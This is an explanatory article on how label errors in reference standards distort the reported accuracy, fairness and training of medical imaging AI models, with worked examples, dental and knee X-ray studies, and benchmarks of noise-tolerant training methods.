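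Suppose researchers test a model on 40,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease. The model is 95% sensitive and 95% specific, and the labels are 90% sensitive and 95% specific. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent of the label errors among diseased patients and among healthy ones, so within each group the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the label is right or wrong.

| True condition | Label | Patients | Flagged by the model |
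|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | positive | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| Diseased | negative | 200 | 190 |
| Healthy | positive | 1,900 | 95 |
| Healthy | negative | 36,100 | 1,805 |

More than half of the 3,700 patients labeled positive are healthy. The model flags 1,805 of the 3,700 (1,710 diseased and 95 healthy), so its apparent sensitivity is 48.8%, even though it detects 95% of diseased patients. The gap arises mainly because the model correctly clears 1,805 healthy patients who were labeled as ill. Apparent specificity falls only slightly, to 94.5%, because only 200 of the 36,300 patients labeled negative have the disease.

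For the general case, let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $Se_M$ and $Sp_M$ the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_L$ and $Sp_L$ those of the labels. Then

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi\,Se_L\,Se_M + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_L)(1-Sp_M)}{\pi\,Se_L + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_L)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,Sp_L\,Sp_M + \pi\,(1-Se_L)(1-Se_M)}{(1-\pi)\,Sp_L + \pi\,(1-Se_L)}$$

The numerator of the first formula adds up all patients, diseased and healthy alike, who have both a positive label and a positive model prediction. The denominator counts all the positive labels. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives equivalent formulas in patient counts.

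If half the patients have the disease, the same model and the same quality of labels give an apparent sensitivity of 90.3%, because only 1,000 of the 19,000 positive labels are now false. Apparent specificity falls to 86.4%, because 2,000 diseased patients now have negative labels. Two hospitals with equally good labels could therefore report sensitivities of 49% and 90% for the same model just because the disease is more common among one hospital's patients.

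At 5% prevalence, raising label sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts a model's apparent sensitivity only from 49% to 51%, while raising label specificity from 95% to 99% lifts it from 49% to 79%. Apparent sensitivity depends on the share of positive labels that are correct, and for a perfect model it equals that share. A perfect pneumonia detector would therefore score a sensitivity of only 40% to 45% against the MIMIC-CXR labels, if Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists judged those labels correctly and their 20 images were typical.

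### A simulation of language-model labels

In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when a language model extracts the test labels from radiology reports. They generated artificial sets of 10,000 cases in which 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% had the disease, and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%.

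The paper starts with a diagnostic model that never makes a mistake. At 10% prevalence, lowering label specificity from 100% to 90% cut the model's apparent sensitivity from 100% to about 53%, even with perfect label sensitivity. (The abstract pairs the 53% with a label specificity of 95%, but the results section gives 90%, which matches the formula. At 95%, the formula gives 69%.) At 30% prevalence, the apparent sensitivity never fell below 79.4%. At 90% prevalence, the large drop was in specificity instead, with a label sensitivity of 90% reducing the model's apparent specificity to about 53%.

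Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that anyone using a language model to label a rare finding should write its instructions to avoid false positives, even if the model then misses some cases. This is sensible advice for measuring sensitivity, but the missed cases would matter more if the labels were also used for training.

The simulated labels were also fairly good, with sensitivity and specificity never below 90%. Label sensitivity can be far lower when reports leave out findings, as many did with enlarged hearts, no matter how well the language model reads the reports.

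### When the model and the labels err together

Label errors and model errors are often not independent. A radiologist and a model may miss the same faint shadow, and a model trained on one labeller's output can learn some of that labeller's mistakes.

In the extreme case, a model reproduces the label for each of the 40,000 patients. Its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, but it misses 200 of the 2,000 diseased patients and flags 1,900 healthy ones. The model that was 95% sensitive is better, but its apparent sensitivity was 49%, so a developer comparing the two on these labels would choose the wrong one.

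Most models will be somewhere in between. Let $c_D$ be the amount by which the share of diseased patients whom label and model both call positive exceeds $Se_L\,Se_M$, the share expected under independence, and let $c_H$ be the corresponding excess among healthy patients. The numerator of the apparent sensitivity then grows by

$$\pi\,c_D + (1-\pi)\,c_H$$

while the denominator stays the same. Shared errors push the apparent sensitivity up, false positive labels pull it down, and the published figure can end up on either side of the truth.

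Wrong labels can greatly inflate a test's apparent sensitivity when the test and the reference standard tend to miss the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the test finds 80% of cases, while the reference standard finds only half but has no false positives. If their errors are independent, the test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients, it is 96%.

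Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated a gap of 37 percentage points between the best and worst cases for a model that is 95% sensitive and specific, at 10% prevalence, with a label sensitivity of 90% and a label specificity of 95%. Under their definitions, the model's apparent sensitivity is 63% if the model and labels agree as little as possible, 65% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they agree as much as possible. The score a study will report therefore can't be determined from the accuracy of the labels and the model alone.

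Statistical corrections can fail when a model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same cases. Sherwin solved the formulas in reverse, so that a study can recover a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy and the known error rates of the reference standard. In the paper's example, an apparent sensitivity of 76% becomes 91%, and an apparent specificity of 80% becomes 86%. The method assumes independent errors, which Sherwin considers reasonable when the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms. The assumption may hold for the problem that prompted the paper, a brain scan judged against clinical criteria for a form of dementia, but it is much less plausible when a model and a radiologist examine the same X-ray. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several corrections on simulated data with linked errors, and all of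 them performed poorly. Researchers who audit a sample of labels can avoid the assumption by also running the model on the audited cases and counting how often the model and the original label are both wrong.

Wrong labels can do less harm when researchers only want to know which of two models is better. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard could leave the estimated difference in sensitivity between two tests fairly accurate, but the estimate was strongly biased when only one test shared the reference standard's errors. In the example with 40,000 patients, a weaker model with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and independent errors would score 46%, compared with 49% for the better model. The models are ranked correctly, but the true gap of five points shrinks by about half. The model that copies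 the labels has the same true accuracy as the weaker model, yet it scores 100%.

### Forty-four dental studies

In dentistry, researchers have compared ordinary X-rays with both tissue samples and three-dimensional scans, so there is some evidence on which of these situations applies. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed AI studies of apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. The disease destroys bone, which leaves a dark patch on an X-ray, but the surrounding bone can hide the patch.

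A study of 67 teeth from human cadavers used microscopic examination of the tissue as the reference standard. Readers identified 27% of the confirmed disease on a single digital X-ray and 89% on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional dental scan. Dentists also disagree about what X-rays show. In the largest comparison that Alkhattab and Bokhary found, two specialists read 1,717 X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth, with a kappa of 0.56.

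Alkhattab and Bokhary searched the medical database PubMed in August and September 2026 and found 44 studies that met their criteria. They used each study's methods section to find out where its labels came from.

| Source of the labels | Studies |
|---|---|
| A person's reading of the same image the model analysed | 33 |
| Impossible to determine | 1 |
| Cone-beam CT, for a model that analysed ordinary X-rays | 5 |
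| Tissue | 1 |
| Outcome of treatment years later | 2 |
| The same image combined with other information | 2 |

Of the 44 studies, 34 (77%) either took their labels from a reading of the same image the model analysed or did not disclose enough to tell. Using a better scan as input did not solve the problem, since none of the eleven studies whose models analysed cone-beam CT had labels independent of that scan. Only 17 of the 44 reported a measure of agreement for their own labels.

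These percentages describe the studies the search found. Alkhattab and Bokhary do not present them as estimates for the whole field, because the search was not designed to be exhaustive and no second person repeated the screening. They used a language model to help screen and code the studies, and checked every classification of a reference standard against the study's own wording.

A sensitivity from one of the 33 studies is a rate of agreement between a model and a person looking at the same picture. To show what that could mean, Alkhattab and Bokhary assume that a model responds only to what makes a reader say "lesion". If $Se_A$ and $Sp_A$ are the reported sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_L$ is the label sensitivity, then

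$$\text{true sensitivity} = Se_A\,Se_L + (1-Sp_A)(1-Se_L)$$

The first term covers diseased teeth that the reader marked, and the second covers diseased teeth that the reader missed but the model flags by accident. With a reported sensitivity of 90%, a reported specificity of 98% and a label sensitivity of 27%, the result is 0.243 + 0.015, or about 26%. A comparison with cone-beam CT in living patients gave a label sensitivity of 55%. With that figure, the result is about 50%.

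Alkhattab and Bokhary insist that this is a scenario, not a correction for any published study. A model would do better than the formula predicts if it picked up traces of disease that readers overlook, and somewhat worse if it tended to miss the same lesions they do. Researchers who have only the readers' labels cannot tell which is the case.

### One product, two reference standards

The review uses Diagnocat, a commercial program for dental images, to illustrate the problem. In *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, Issa, Jaber and colleagues (2023) compared it with one expert and one trainee who read the same 20 X-rays of 60 teeth. Its sensitivity was 92.3%. In *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025) ran it on X-rays of 339 teeth and used cone-beam CT as the reference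 standard. Two root canal specialists read the CT scans without knowing the X-ray results and found lesions at 121 teeth. Diagnocat flagged 58 of these on the X-rays, a sensitivity of 47.9%. Two other specialists who read the X-rays found 79, or 65.3%.

The difference between 92.3% and 47.9% can't all be due to the labels. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that the two studies differed in size, design and patients, and 60 teeth is a small sample. But the counts from Allihaibi and colleagues allow a fairer comparison within one set of teeth. Those counts imply that the specialists marked 84 teeth on the X-rays, five of them wrongly, and that Diagnocat flagged 57 of those 84. If the specialists' reading had been the label, Diagnocat's sensitivity would have been 68% instead of 48%.

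The same counts show that the errors were linked. Diagnocat missed 63 of the 121 diseased teeth and the specialists missed 42. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 22 or so teeth. In fact they both missed the same 41, so the program also missed nearly every lesion that the specialists overlooked on the X-ray.

The choice of reference labels can also distort a tool's measured accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) gave Diagnocat the cone-beam CT scans of 177 teeth and compared its answers with two sets of readings. Against specialists' readings of the scans, its sensitivity was 84.2% and its specificity 93.4%. Against a reading of ordinary X-rays of the same teeth, its sensitivity rose to 89.2% but its specificity dropped to 71.4%.

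The X-ray reading had missed 36 of the 101 lesions visible on the scans. Diagnocat flagged 32 teeth that were negative on X-ray, and the paper's counts imply that 27 of these had a lesion on the scan, so most of its apparent false alarms were correct. The program had information that the X-ray reader lacked, and lesions it found that the reader had missed were counted as errors. The higher specificity of 93.4% is also uncertain, because the specialists and the program examined the same scans and could have made the same errors.

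### The knee X-ray experiment

Wrong or disputed labels also affect studies of how people work with AI, because researchers use labels to decide which answers were right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) report an experiment in which they scored the same answers against two sets of labels.

Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students, aged 15 to 18 and without medical training, looked at 50 knee X-rays and decided whether each showed osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint. Every student did this once alone and once with an AI program, at least four weeks apart and in random order. In the AI session, the students answered before they saw the program's predictions and could then change their answers. The researchers had chosen the images so that the program would be right on 35 of the 50, which made it persuasive but sometimes misleading.

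The original labels came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public collection with knees graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). Of the 50 images, 25 had grade 0 and 25 had grade 2 or higher. None had grade 1, which means doubtful. Measured against these labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help. The odds of a correct answer were 1.23 times as high with the program as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.40, p = 0.002), which most readers would take as good evidence that the program helped.

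A new panel of one radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels and settled disagreements in a meeting. They judged five of the 25 "healthy" knees to be arthritic. They also graded 23 of the 50 images as grade 1, which is indeterminate, and the main analysis excluded these. On the other 27 images, accuracy was 78.4% without the program and 80.8% with it. The odds ratio was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.45, p = 0.178), so the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

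Only six of the 27 remaining knees were healthy, so a student who answered "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. Both percentages are therefore less impressive than they look beside the original 60%.

### What changed the result

The loss of significance is weaker evidence than it seems. Odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16 are close together, and dropping nearly half of the images was bound to make the second one less certain. Baltay and colleagues checked this by scoring the same 27 images against the original labels, and the benefit was again not significant (odds ratio 1.14, p = 0.087). Most of the change in the main result therefore came from excluding images rather than from the five knees with a new diagnosis.

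The original benefit had come mainly from the 23 indeterminate images. Judged by the original labels, seeing the program's prediction led students to change 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong on those images, compared with 68 and 33 on the other 27. The program had learned from labels in the same collection, so its advice moved students towards that collection's labels on knees that the panel could not place in either class.

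Baltay and colleagues tested the relabelling directly by keeping all 50 images and assigning the indeterminate ones to a class. The benefit almost disappeared when they counted these images as healthy (odds ratio 1.02). When they counted them as arthritic, a small benefit remained but was not significant (1.11, p = 0.271). These results are better evidence than the main comparison that the benefit depended on the original labels.

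The experiment also doesn't show that the program was useless, because two secondary analyses of the 27 images found a small benefit. One compared each student's answers before and after the prediction appeared, and found that 61 answers improved and 40 got worse (p = 0.046).

The new panel's grades are not a safe standard either. Before the three readers met, their kappa was only 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on the simpler question of whether a knee was positive or negative. Images that had received identical sets of grades sometimes ended up with different final grades after discussion. Baltay and colleagues also suggest that the panel may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a knee abnormal, since it gave higher grades on average than the original collection (1.43 against 1.22). In that case, the five new diagnoses would reflect the lower threshold, and the original labels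 need not have been wrong. The firmest conclusion, which Baltay and colleagues also draw, is that the result depended on which experts' labels were used.

Other findings were even less stable. Under the original labels, extraverted students were less accurate, and the association survived a correction for testing several traits. Under the panel's labels, the association disappeared and the estimate had the opposite sign. The kind of mistake students made by trusting the program also depended on how the researchers labeled the indeterminate knees. When they counted those knees as healthy, 247 of the 354 wrong predictions that students accepted were false alarms. Counting them as arthritic raised the number of accepted wrong predictions to 533, all of which were missed disease.

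### Label errors that differ between groups of patients

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to check whether a model is fair, which is to compare its false positive and false negative rates between groups of patients. The comparison relies on the labels being equally good in every group.

Heart disease labels may miss more cases in women than in men. Doctors diagnose hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, when the heart wall measures at least 15 mm. Women's heart walls are thinner on average, so a woman's heart has to thicken proportionally more than a man's to reach that threshold. *Sex-specific cardiovascular risk factors in the UK Biobank* links the underdiagnosis of women to the lack of sex-specific criteria and reports that doctors diagnose the disease in three men for every two women.

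Suppose a study includes 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 200 true cases in each group. (The numbers are invented, and the disease is much rarer than this.) 180 of the diseased men and 120 of the diseased women are labeled as cases, with no false positives. If a model learns to measure the wall and apply the 15 mm rule, it will match every label. The study will then report a sensitivity of 100% for both sexes, missing the 30-point gap between the model's true sensitivity in men (90%) and in women (60%).

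Wrong labels can also make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a second model finds 90% of the disease and clears 90% of the healthy patients in both sexes, with errors independent of the labels. Among patients labelled healthy, it flags 152 of 880 women (17%) and 98 of 820 men (12%), so it seems to raise more false alarms in women. But 72 of those 152 women really have the disease. If a developer tried to remove the apparent unfairness by making the model more cautious about flagging women, it would miss more women who have the disease.

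Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) describe both effects in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They write that the harm from a systematic error in the training labels is undetectable if the test set repeats the error. One of their examples is the underdiagnosis of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small blood vessels that doctors believe affects mainly women. Random errors that are more common in one group can make a model look worse for that group even when it performs equally well in both.

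Published performance gaps between groups are hard to interpret without knowing the label error rate for each group. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found that models for heart failure missed more recorded cases in women and raised more false alarms in men. If the records left out more women than men with the disease, the true gap could be wider than the reported one.

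For chest X-rays, wrong labels may instead make a difference between patient groups look larger than it is. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used the "No Finding" label in MIMIC-CXR to measure how often a model called abnormal X-rays normal. The rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. But Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that label noise in standard chest X-ray datasets is highest in the oldest patients, and Johnson and colleagues' hand-labelled sample had already shown "No Finding" to be a poor label. Some of the difference may come from label errors, though nobody can say how much without checking the labels separately for old and young patients.

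*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that models underdiagnosed several groups, including female, Black and Hispanic patients, across three public datasets. It called for careful audits of automatic labels, arguing that researchers had accepted the labelling programs as reliable without establishing how well they worked in different groups.

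Biased labels can also produce a real gap when developers choose a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with models that classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. The images came from three makes of scanner. For one make at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of patients in the second-highest density category as "not dense". They then set each model's threshold to allow 10% false positives on a validation set (cases set aside for this purpose) and measured the model's performance on correct labels.

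When the error affected the make that supplied 89% of the images, the model still found 89.8% of the dense breasts from those scanners if the validation labels were correct. With the same error in the validation labels, it found only 51.8%. Many of the relabelled breasts still scored high and now counted as false positives. To keep false positives at 10%, the threshold had to rise, and a large share of the truly dense breasts then fell below it.

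Even with correct validation labels, when the error affected the scanner make that supplied 2.7% of the images, the share of dense breasts found on those scanners fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. Results for the other two makes barely changed, so an overall score would hardly have changed either. The model could tell the makes apart perfectly, and Stanley and colleagues leave open whether groups defined by sex or ethnicity would behave in the same way. Evidence from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on how recognisable the group is. When researchers mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases in the training data, the harm to that group grew with the model's ability to distinguish it from the rest.

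## Can training methods that tolerate wrong labels replace an audit?

An audit takes expert time, and there is a good case for not using that time on training labels. Neural networks often learn the right pattern from a large number of faulty labels, and many published methods help them do so. If the mistakes cancel out over 100,000 X-rays, correcting a few hundred labels will hardly change the model.

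### Learning from mostly wrong labels

The best-known early evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. At the highest ratio, about 11 in every 101 labels were right, when guessing would give about 10. A network trained on this mixture recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy stayed at 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

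The result also held when the wrong labels favoured particular digits, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. To reach 90% accuracy, however, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without reducing the number of correct ones. In a hospital dataset, each wrong label replaces a correct one, which they found more harmful.

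Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks need no special help if errors are random and the data are unlimited. The reason is easy to see with two classes. Let $\eta$ be the true probability of disease given an image, and let $\rho$ be the chance that a label is flipped. Then

$$P(\text{positive label}) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\eta$$

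As long as $\rho$ is below one half, this probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\eta$ does. A network that learned the faulty labels perfectly would therefore make the same decisions as one that learned from correct labels. With $K$ classes, the proof holds for error rates up to $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes.

Most medical labels are wrong more often in one direction. If $Se_L$ and $Sp_L$ are the label sensitivity and label specificity, the formula becomes

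$$P(\text{positive label}) = Se_L\,\eta + (1-Sp_L)(1-\eta)$$

If labels have a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate below 40%, no image has more than a 40% chance of a positive label, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 would never report the disease. But the chance of a positive label still rises with the probability of disease, $\eta$, so the model would rank patients correctly, and a lower threshold would fix its decisions.

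This is one of the best arguments for training on report-derived labels without checking them, but it assumes that reports are equally likely to omit the disease for every patient who has it. Suppose radiologists tend not to mention a large heart in patients with a pacemaker, because everyone already knows about the heart disease. The pacemaker is visible in the image, so the network will learn to score those patients lower, and changing the threshold won't correct the ranking.

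### Four ways to help a network

Real datasets are finite, and a network that trains for long enough starts to memorise individual wrong labels. Methods to prevent this usually change the penalty for a wrong answer, the choice of training cases or the labels themselves.

Loss correction adjusts the penalty with a matrix of label-error probabilities. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, define $T_{ij}$ as the probability that a case of true class $i$ has label $j$. Suppose labels for an enlarged heart have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. With the diseased class first,

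$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.60 & 0.40\\ 0.05 & 0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

Take an X-ray that shows a large heart but has a negative label, because the radiologist left the heart out of the report. The model gives a probability of 0.9 for an enlarged heart. Ordinary training would impose a penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.3. "Forward" correction instead uses the probability that the recorded label would appear if the model were right:

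$$\ell_{\text{forward}} = -\ln \sum_i T_{i,\text{label}}\;\hat p_i$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the model's probability for class $i$. The sum is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.455, which reduces the penalty to 0.79. The penalty is therefore much smaller when the model is right about a heart finding that the report omitted.

"Backward" correction multiplies the list of possible penalties by the inverse of the matrix:

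$$\ell_{\text{backward}} = T^{-1}\,\ell$$

For the same X-ray, the ordinary penalties are 0.105 for a positive label and 2.303 for a negative one. Backward correction changes them to −1.493 and 2.502. Of the hearts that are enlarged, 60% have a positive label and 40% a negative one, so the average corrected penalty is 0.6 × (−1.493) + 0.4 × 2.502 = 0.105, the same as with correct labels. Patrini and colleagues proved that, with the right matrix, both backward and forward correction lead to the same best model as clean labels. Forward correction did better in their experiments.

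The matrix is hard to estimate. Its entries are the label sensitivity, the label specificity and their complements, which a label audit measures. Patrini and colleagues note that practitioners can often estimate the error rates by cleaning a subset of the training data. They also describe a way to estimate the matrix from faulty labels alone, using the network's output for an example that undoubtedly belongs to its class. In their experiments, the quality of this estimate limited the method's performance. For labels taken from radiology reports, the estimate is likely to understate the error rates, because a radiologist is least likely to omit the most obviously enlarged heart.

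A simpler approach is a loss that limits the influence of outliers. The usual logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If a model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6, and at 0.001 it is 6.9. With an absolute penalty of one minus the probability, these become 0.99 and 0.999, so a few badly wrong labels can't dominate training. However, unusual patients with correct labels lose influence too. Yang, Triendl and colleagues add in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records* (2024) that a mislabelled patient need not be an outlier, since disease ranges from mild to severe.

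Other methods give less weight to cases with a high loss, or drop them. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a high loss early in training often points to a wrong label. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects low-loss cases for the other. Someone has to supply the share of wrong labels, because it determines how many cases each network passes on (about 80% if 20% of the labels are wrong). A high loss can also mean that a case is rare or difficult, and Wei and colleagues point out that other researchers deliberately train more on such cases.

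Relabelling keeps every case but changes its label during training. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one form, which takes a weighted average of the recorded label and the model's prediction. With equal weights, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.1 become a label of 0.55. This works if the model is already mostly right. If it has learned a systematic error, relabelling will spread that error to cases that had correct labels.

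Yang and colleagues provide some of the better medical evidence for training methods that tolerate wrong labels. They trained networks to recognise COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs recorded at 22,737 emergency visits in Portsmouth, England. They relabelled up to 40% of the positive patients as negative, along with 0.5% of the negative patients as positive. Their preferred method adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions for patients it represents internally as similar. It needs neither clean labels nor an estimate of the error rate.

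The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Ordinary training reached 0.884 with no added errors and 0.856 when 40% of positive labels were missing. The added penalty brought the second figure back to 0.884. The largest gain was on patients from Oxford's first wave of COVID-19, from 0.805 to 0.842. But on those patients, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether flagged patients really have the disease, fell from 0.122 to 0.090. The researchers had also removed the positive labels at random, which is about the easiest kind of one-sided error to tolerate.

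### Adding errors on purpose

Jang and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper partly in reply to the digit experiment. They doubted that a result on images 28 pixels wide would apply to X-rays more than 1,000 pixels wide. They used their 15,783 Korean X-rays with labels checked against CT, and drew samples of the same size from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. In each dataset they flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels at random, trained the same network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, and tested it on unaltered labels. The table gives the fall in AUC compared with no added errors (negative values mean it rose).

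| Labels flipped | Korean X-rays | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

The fall in performance became statistically significant when 2% label errors were added to the Korean X-rays, but only at 32% on the two public collections. Jang and colleagues concluded that the public collections looked robust because they already contained so many errors that a few more made little difference.

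Existing errors could produce this pattern in two ways. Their radiologist disagreed with about a third of the ChestX-ray14 labels. First, if a third are wrong at random, flipping another 16% also corrects some of them, so the error rate rises only from 33% to 39%. Second, the test labels, which were not flipped, contain the same kinds of errors. With two classes of equal size and a third of the test labels wrong at random, the measured change in AUC is only a third of the true change. The drop of 0.197 on the Korean data would then appear as about 0.07. The drop on ChestX-ray14 was only 0.014, so existing errors probably explain some of the difference but not all of it.

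The Korean figures are also doubtful. It is hard to see why flipping one label in a hundred would cause a drop of 0.08. Jang and colleagues describe no repeat runs and acknowledge that 20 passes through the data were not always enough for training to settle, so some of the drop may be chance variation between runs. The p-values do not fit the results either. With 3,291 images in the Korean test set, a drop of 0.08 would be highly significant by the standard-error formula the paper cites, yet the reported p-value is 0.08. On CheXpert, a drop of 0.048 has a p-value of 0.86, while a smaller drop of 0.028 has one below 0.001. This experiment can't support a precise threshold for damage, although Wei and colleagues repeat the finding that 2% of wrong labels is enough.

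Experiments with outlines show more clearly that the kind of error matters. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained networks to outline brain tumours on MRI scans and measured the overlap with the correct outlines by the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Unrealistically large random distortions of the training outlines lowered the score by only 4% to 6%. Moving every training outline five pixels in the same direction lowered it by about 10%, and moving them 30 pixels lowered it by about 53% for three of the four networks.

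The random warping was an easy test because the software drew a new distortion each time it fed an image to the network, which could average the distortions out over many passes. A hospital dataset usually has one outline per image, so any mistake in it is repeated on every pass. Yet one consistent error, removing the left half of every tumour outline, lowered performance by only 5% to 8%.

Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, ran a similar experiment on dental X-rays from Berlin. Two dentists drew boxes round calculus (hardened plaque), and the researchers enlarged or shrank the boxes before training a detection program. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and reference boxes was at least half the total area they covered. With accurate boxes, the program's average precision was 0.77.

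When the researchers doubled the area of every training box, precision on accurate test boxes dropped to 0.24. When the test boxes were enlarged by the same amount as the training boxes, precision did not fall significantly until the boxes were more than 60 times too large. The program had learned to draw oversized boxes, and this could not be detected with a test set that contained the same error. The drop is partly due to the scoring rule, because a box with twice the correct area overlaps by exactly half, and anything larger counts as a miss. The program still found the calculus but drew the wrong box around it, which would matter more to a surgeon planning an operation than to a dentist deciding whether to clean a tooth.

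Inconsistent boxes did much less harm. Büttner and colleagues left a third of the boxes accurate, enlarged a third and shrank a third. Even when they changed the area by 30%, precision on accurate test boxes was 0.76. Testing on inconsistent boxes made the program look worse than it was, and measured precision fell significantly with a change of only 20%.

### Tests on errors that people and software really made

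*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, December 2025) presents LNMBench, which compares ten noise-tolerant methods on seven medical image datasets. The comparison covers random label errors, artificial errors that depend on the image, and errors from real annotation.

The methods often helped with artificial errors, though sometimes no more than stopping training early did. On images of bowel tissue with half the labels replaced at random, ordinary training ended with an accuracy of 52%, against 83% for co-teaching. But when the researchers kept the version of the ordinary model that did best on a validation set with equally faulty labels, its accuracy was 93%, so stopping before the network memorised the errors was enough. When half the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image, stopping early gave 76%, while a method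 called SCE, which limits the influence of outliers, reached 90%. Every method failed when 90% of the labels were wrong.

The real errors came from three datasets. In DRTiD, community health workers graded 3,100 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and experts later supplied consensus grades. In Kaggle DR+, ophthalmologists regraded a larger collection of retinal images. In CheXpert, models trained on labels derived from reports and were tested on images labelled by radiologists. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and one method of each kind. Each model was again chosen by its score on a validation set with faulty labels.

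| Training | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4% | 67.2% | 34.3% |
| Error matrix (VolMinNet) | 47.7% | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| Limited outliers (SCE) | 55.1% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| Dropping cases (co-teaching) | 36.9% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Relabelling (DISC) | 44.3% | 53.9% | 33.6% |

Across all ten methods and three datasets, only 8 of the 30 results beat ordinary training. The count is also 8 by average accuracy over the last five passes, although SCE then beats ordinary training on all three datasets.

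Methods that drop cases did particularly badly with rare classes. On a set of skin images with 20% artificial label errors, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two uncommon classes early in training and never recognised either. On DRTiD, it failed completely on the two most severe of the five disease grades. Handling unusual cases as suspected label errors is risky in medicine because those cases are often the ones that matter.

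The comparison may somewhat understate what these methods can do. Ma and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, which were mostly chosen for everyday photographs, and left out methods designed for medical data because no public code was available. They modified DISC to accept rare classes more readily, which raised its accuracy on the three datasets to 58.2%, 68.9% and 41.2%. The modified version beat ordinary training on two of them, so better methods are possible.

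The 2026 benchmark by Bujotzek and colleagues tested four tolerant methods on outlines, in a simulation of hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging images. Five of its six datasets contained real disagreement between annotators, and the other used software-generated outlines. For each image in the five datasets, the network learned from one annotator's outline, chosen at random, and the researchers scored it against a consensus of all the annotators. They compared the tolerant methods with ordinary training, in which the hospitals simply average their models.

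Averaged over the six datasets, ordinary training's Dice score fell from 70.6 out of 100 with clean outlines to 65.8 when all the training outlines were faulty. FedSelect, the best-ranked tolerant method, scored 67.1, recovering about a quarter of the drop. Only some of the improvements over ordinary training were statistically significant, and two of the four methods often did worse than ordinary training. One of these two, FedCorr, which relabels cases, scored 74.4 on retinal photographs with faulty outlines, compared with 86.1 for ordinary training.

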